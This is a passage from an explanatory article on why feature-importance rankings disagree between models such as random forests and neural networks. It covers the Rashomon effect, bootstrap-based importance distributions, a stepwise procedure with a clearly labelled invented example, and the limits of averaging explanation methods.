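Retraining can have a very large effect, though, when features are strongly correlated. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, 69% of all feature pairs in the breast cancer data fall within the same correlated group. If retraining put each of these pairs in random order, two copies of one model would order 35% of all pairs differently and have a Kendall correlation of only 0.31. The swap rates of 28% to 48% mentioned earlier suggest that this limit is plausible. A forest and a network with a Kendall correlation of 0.3 on such data might disagree no more than two forests would.

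### Equally good models can use different features

Many different models can often fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. These models can rank features differently even when there is no noise and the importance measure is the same.

The earlier house table lists floor area in both square metres and square feet. Boosted trees that always break ties in favour of the first column will never use the second. A network tends to use both, because training adjusts the weights of two identical inputs by the same amounts. The two models could make identical predictions and still have the following scores.

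| | Floor area (m²) | Floor area (sq ft) | Distance from centre | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 40 | 0 | 30 | Floor area |
| Network | 20 | 20 | 30 | Distance |

Both rankings correctly describe their models. Which column each model relies on is a side effect of how its algorithm trains and has nothing to do with houses.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) suggests that such differences are common. It draws on 93,510 comparisons of tree-based, linear and neural models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In more than a third of the comparisons, the models' predictions were attributed to different features, and the pattern held for both SHAP and LIME. The paper concludes that the type of model is the main cause. But SHAP and LIME also run models on artificial inputs, so the disagreements could partly reflect behaviour that never affects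 a real prediction.

Models of the same type can disagree too. In *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026), several ensembles classified hot, massive stars about equally well. SHAP identified a core of features that were important to all of them, but each also relied on parts of the spectrum that the others used less. So a difference between one forest and one network doesn't necessarily hold for forests and networks in general.

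Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, studied how much a feature's importance can vary among good models. They define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss on the data. To show how unstable this set is, they drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 rows and found that the number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across the samples.

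One feature's importance changed just as much. In one sample, it ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 among the good models, so some of them didn't need the feature at all. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model relies on the feature. Reporting the range across all good models, as Fisher and colleagues proposed, therefore doesn't protect an analyst from a misleading sample. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each analyse a single model can reach different conclusions about which variables matter, even with identical data.

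Donnelly and colleagues' solution combines both kinds of variation. They draw many bootstrap samples, find all the good models for each sample and compute the feature's importance in every one. For any value $k$, they then calculate

$$\text{RID}_j(k) = \text{average over samples of } \frac{\text{number of good models in which feature } j \text{ scores at most } k}{\text{number of good models}}$$

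Suppose one sample has four good models, and the feature scores at most 0.1 in one of them. Another sample has 1,000 good models, and the feature scores at most 0.1 in 900 of them. The result for $k = 0.1$ is (0.25 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.58. Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. The full curve shows how likely each level of importance is across good models and plausible datasets, and the method works with almost any importance measure.

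The calculation requires a complete list of the good models, or at least a way to measure how many there are. Software can produce such a list for small decision trees, but not for neural networks. An analyst can retrain a network many times, but this finds only the good models that the training procedure tends to reach.

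## How can one tell where a disagreement comes from?

If a forest's MDI ranking differs from a network's post-hoc ranking, an analyst can trace the difference by changing one thing at a time. Krishna and colleagues compared different measures on the same model, while *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* applies the same measure to different models. Explaining the difference requires both kinds of comparison, along with retraining each model to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

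### The procedure

1. Check that both models predict well on new rows and that the two rankings cover the same features.
2. Retrain each model with several random seeds, and correlate the rankings from different runs.
3. Apply the network's measure to the forest, and compare the result with the forest's MDI ranking. Only the measure changes.
4. Compare the forest's and the network's rankings under that shared measure. Only the model changes.
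5. Repeat the comparison on simulated data with a known rule.

A feature ranking isn't worth explaining if its model barely beats a constant guess. Differences in how the two models encode features are easier to overlook. A network usually needs a separate yes-or-no column for each category, while a forest may use a single coded column. The analyst can add up the MDI scores of the separate columns, and shuffle those columns together when computing permutation importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes similar checks for explanations of single predictions. The two methods should explain the same model output, use the same features and fill in missing features in the same way. The analyst should also measure each method's sampling error by comparing its results with those from a run with more samples. Disagreement is expected if the methods compute different quantities.

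For step 2, the seed controls a network's starting weights and a forest's row samples and feature draws. Boosted trees without random sampling are the same with every seed, so the analyst has to retrain them on resampled rows. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across seeds. For elite football, the average correlation was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network, so chance could explain only a small gap between the two models. Chance could explain a larger gap in the freight study, where single runs of the same tree ensemble had correlations below 0.8.

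Stability also depends on the measure, so the analyst has to check each combination of model and measure separately. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared networks' heat maps for chest X-rays at two stages of training. With one measure, LayerCAM, the maps from InceptionV3 overlapped more than those from DenseNet201 (0.78 against 0.70). With another, Grad-CAM++, they overlapped less (0.64 against 0.69).

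Some importance measures vary between runs because they rely on random sampling. When Hwang and colleagues repeatedly redrew SHAP's background rows for one trained transformer network on a large credit dataset, the feature with the highest average score across runs for a prediction ranked first in only 70% of them.

### An invented example

Suppose an analyst trains a forest and a network ten times each on a table of house sales with 20 features. The forest's MDI ranking and the network's permutation ranking have an average Spearman correlation of only 0.47. All the numbers in this example are invented.

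| | Forest, MDI | Forest, permutation | Network, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, MDI | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Forest, permutation | | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Network, permutation | | | 0.80 |

Each value is an average over pairs of different runs. The diagonal shows how well retrained copies of one model agree under one measure.

Correlations can't be divided into shares directly, but disagreements can. The quantity $1 - \rho$ is proportional to the sum of squared rank differences, and unrelated random errors simply add to that sum. Two runs of the same model contain that model's noise twice, while a comparison of two different models contains each model's noise once. Chance therefore contributes half of each ranking's disagreement with its own retrained copies:

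$$\text{lasting disagreement} = (1 - \rho_{AB}) - \frac{(1 - r_A) + (1 - r_B)}{2}$$

Here $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation between single runs of A and B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values on the diagonal.

| Comparison | What changes | Total disagreement | Chance | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest MDI and forest permutation | Measure | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Forest permutation and network permutation | Model | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
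| Forest MDI and network permutation | Both | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The total disagreement is 0.53. More than half of it (0.30) comes from comparing MDI with permutation importance, only about a fifth (0.10) from comparing the forest with the network, and the rest (0.13) from chance.

The analyst has to pair scores from different runs even when comparing two measures on the forest. MDI and permutation scores from the same run share that run's random errors, so the formula would subtract too much.

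The two steps don't always add up to the lasting disagreement. If the correlation between forest MDI and network permutation importance were 0.57 instead of 0.47, the lasting disagreement would be 0.30, but the steps would still add up to 0.40. They would then partly cancel, for example because switching to permutation importance moves floor area down the forest's ranking and switching to the network moves it back up. In that case, the analyst should report both steps and the overlap instead of dividing the disagreement into shares.

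Because the network has no MDI score, the analyst can measure the effect of switching from MDI only on the forest. The analyst can also repeat step 4 with SHAP or an ALE score to check whether the model's share of the disagreement depends on the measure. It might, because ordinary shuffling, for example, can distort the two models' scores differently, as Borgonovo and colleagues found in the Boston housing data.

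Published studies seldom report enough for this calculation. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* reports a correlation of −0.14 between LIME and SHAP for the same deep network, so the disagreement can't come from a difference between models. It also reports a correlation of −0.24 between a deep network and a forest on another dataset. The effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the explanation method in that case, because the two rankings also came from different versions of LIME.

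### Finding the cause

If most of the gap comes from the measure, the analyst can replace MDI with an out-of-bag version such as UFI. If the forest's ranking then moves much closer to its permutation ranking, the cause was probably MDI's bias towards features with many possible splits or the credit it gives to noise. Otherwise, the likely causes are interactions and correlations between features. In the ten-row table, interactions alone give A and B opposite rankings. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, traces disagreement between explanations of a single model to how methods count interactions and how they fill in missing features. When features are correlated, two explanations can disagree even about a feature that doesn't interact with any other.

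If most of the gap comes from the model, the analyst can shuffle groups of correlated features together. If the forest and the network then rank the groups similarly, they were probably using different substitutes for the same information. A difference between one forest and one network may also disappear after better tuning. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* that hyperparameter tuning and the choice of agreement metric both affected such comparisons.

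Steps 1 to 4 can't show which ranking is closer to the truth, so step 5 needs a known rule. The analyst can keep the real features, which preserves their correlations, and replace the target with a chosen function of a few features plus noise. A simpler test is to shuffle the real target and retrain. No feature matters then, so a consistently high score for any feature comes from a bias. Ewald and colleagues describe a formal version called PIMP, which compares a feature's real score with its scores from many shuffled targets.

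Ewald and colleagues fitted the linear model mentioned earlier, with the cancelling term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, to data generated by a known rule. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ were independent, $X_2$ was a near copy of $X_1$, and $X_4$ was a noisier copy of $X_3$. The target was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5$ plus a little noise. The linear model and a random forest both explained more than 99% of the variance in new data. Permutation importance found $X_4$ and $X_5$ important in both models, but in the linear model the cancelling term made $X_1$ and $X_2$ look important too. The choice of model therefore changed which features appeared to matter, even though the importance measure was the same and the models were almost equally accurate.

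### Which measure answers which question

When a disagreement comes from the choice of measure, the analyst has to decide which question to ask. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with data on several biomarkers. The doctor would need a different importance measure to find out whether a biomarker is associated with a disease at all, whether it is needed for the best possible prediction, or whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace it.

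| Question | Suitable measure | When a non-zero score is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature predict the target alone? | Train a model on that feature only and compare it with a constant guess | If the models are the best possible |
| Does it add anything to all the other features? | Conditional permutation importance | Always, apart from estimation error |
| Does it add anything to all the other features? | Retrain without the feature | If the models are the best possible |
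| Does it add anything to a chosen set of features? | Train on that set with and without the feature | If the models are the best possible |

"Best possible" means the lowest achievable squared error or log loss, and an analyst can never confirm on real data that a model has reached it. A direct statistical test of association may be simpler than any importance score for checking whether a feature predicts the target on its own.

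Ordinary permutation importance measures how much a finished model relies on a feature. Answering any of these questions with it requires further assumptions. A non-zero score shows that a feature predicts the target by itself only if the feature is independent of the other features among rows with the same target value.

In the test with the known rule, models trained on single features correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ as related to the target. Conditional permutation and retraining identified only $X_5$, a result Ewald and colleagues consider correct. Strictly, $X_4$ also adds some information, because $X_3$ is not an exact copy of it. Removing $X_4$ would raise the lowest achievable squared error from 0.01 to 0.03. But removing $X_5$ would raise it to about 2, so the score of $X_4$ looks like zero on the same scale.

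Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, cover MDI, which Ewald and colleagues leave out. For each meaning of importance, they define when a feature has none, then test whether a score of zero identifies such features. Retraining without a feature passes this test for predictive value, provided one knows the lowest error the chosen type of model can reach with and without the feature. For MDI, they describe the target as "unclear" and find no guarantee for either marginal or conditional relevance.

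In their example, $X_1$ is a fair coin, $X_2$ is an exact copy of it, and the target equals $X_1$. As with the duplicated floor area column, splitting on either feature reduces impurity equally, so different trees can choose different features and both can get positive scores. But $X_2$ adds no information about the target once $X_1$ is known, so a positive MDI score is not evidence of conditional relevance.

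In the ten-row table, B alone carries no information about the target, but it has a normalised MDI of 0.64 in the tree that splits on A first. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is marginally relevant. The coin example can't show this, because each coin predicts the target perfectly alone. A score of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant either. If the software always broke ties in favour of the first column, $X_2$ in the coin example would get a score of zero despite being a perfect predictor.

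Although MDI comes with no guarantee, it mostly gave results similar to those from retraining without each feature when Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with six structured features and 12 columns of noise. The main exception was data in which the rule used both features from several nearly identical pairs. MDI gave these features high scores, while retraining gave them little importance because each could replace its partner. The MDI scores came from a CART model, so the results may not carry over to forests, which spread credit over many trees.

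### Should one average the measures?

Another response to disagreement is to combine the rankings. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2021) call this feature importance fusion in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*. They trained a random forest, boosted trees, a support vector machine and a deep network on 45 simulated datasets. They computed permutation importance and SHAP for all four models and integrated gradients for the network, then combined the nine sets of scores in several ways. The simplest was to take the mean, while a majority vote averaged only the scores that gave a feature its most common rank.

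Overall, fusion had 15% less error than using one measure across several models. The table gives the mean absolute error of the importance scores, multiplied by 100.

| Share of features that affect the target | Permutation only | SHAP only | Mean of all | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 16.5 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The mean beat SHAP by less than one standard deviation in all three rows. The majority vote did much better when every feature mattered, but worse than either single measure when only a few did, as is common in real tabular data.

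The simulated data also suited fusion. The generator makes the target a weighted sum of features that are independent by default. In such data, permutation importance and SHAP should rank the features in the same order apart from estimation error, which averaging reduces. Rengasamy and colleagues left out MDI because it is biased towards features with many values, and LIME because it is unstable and approximates global importance poorly. Their tests therefore don't show the effect of averaging a forest's MDI with a network's LIME scores.

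The mathematical argument for averaging has the same limitation. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proves that an average of several explanations does at least as well as the typical single one. Suppose the true importance is 0 and two measures give 1 and 3. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5, while their mean of 2 has a squared error of 4. The mean is therefore more accurate than the typical measure but less accurate than the better one. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), which also averages explanations, assumes that all the methods are equally good estimators, and therefore that they all estimate a single true value.

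MDI and permutation importance measure different quantities. In the ten-row table, MDI gives A and B shares of 0.36 and 0.64, while permutation importance gives them 0.61 and 0.39 after scaling. Averaging them gives 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that the features matter almost equally. Both scores are exact, so averaging removes no error. The average doesn't describe the splits, the model's reliance on each feature or what either feature adds to the other.

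Later tools make fusion easier or more selective without solving this problem. The Python toolbox *EFI* (2022) can combine SHAP, LIME and permutation scores from several models in one command, but this mixes the effects of measure and model, which an analyst would need to separate. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) optimises the weights instead of treating all methods equally, but someone still has to decide what makes an explanation good. Rengasamy and colleagues accept that poor measures can dilute the best one, and recommend investigating the cause when the measures show no consensus.

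Averaging one measure over retrained copies of one type of model is easier to justify, because every score answers the same question. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the features can both describe each model correctly and stay the same after retraining. Its solution is to average SHAP scores over many models and report a tie if a pair has no reliable order. To keep the risk of ordering a pair wrongly at about 5%, one needs roughly

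$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If floor area leads the number of rooms by 0.02 on average and the standard deviation is 0.10, this takes 68 models. With a lead of 0.05, 11 are enough. The average describes what these models have in common, so it may not match any single one of them.
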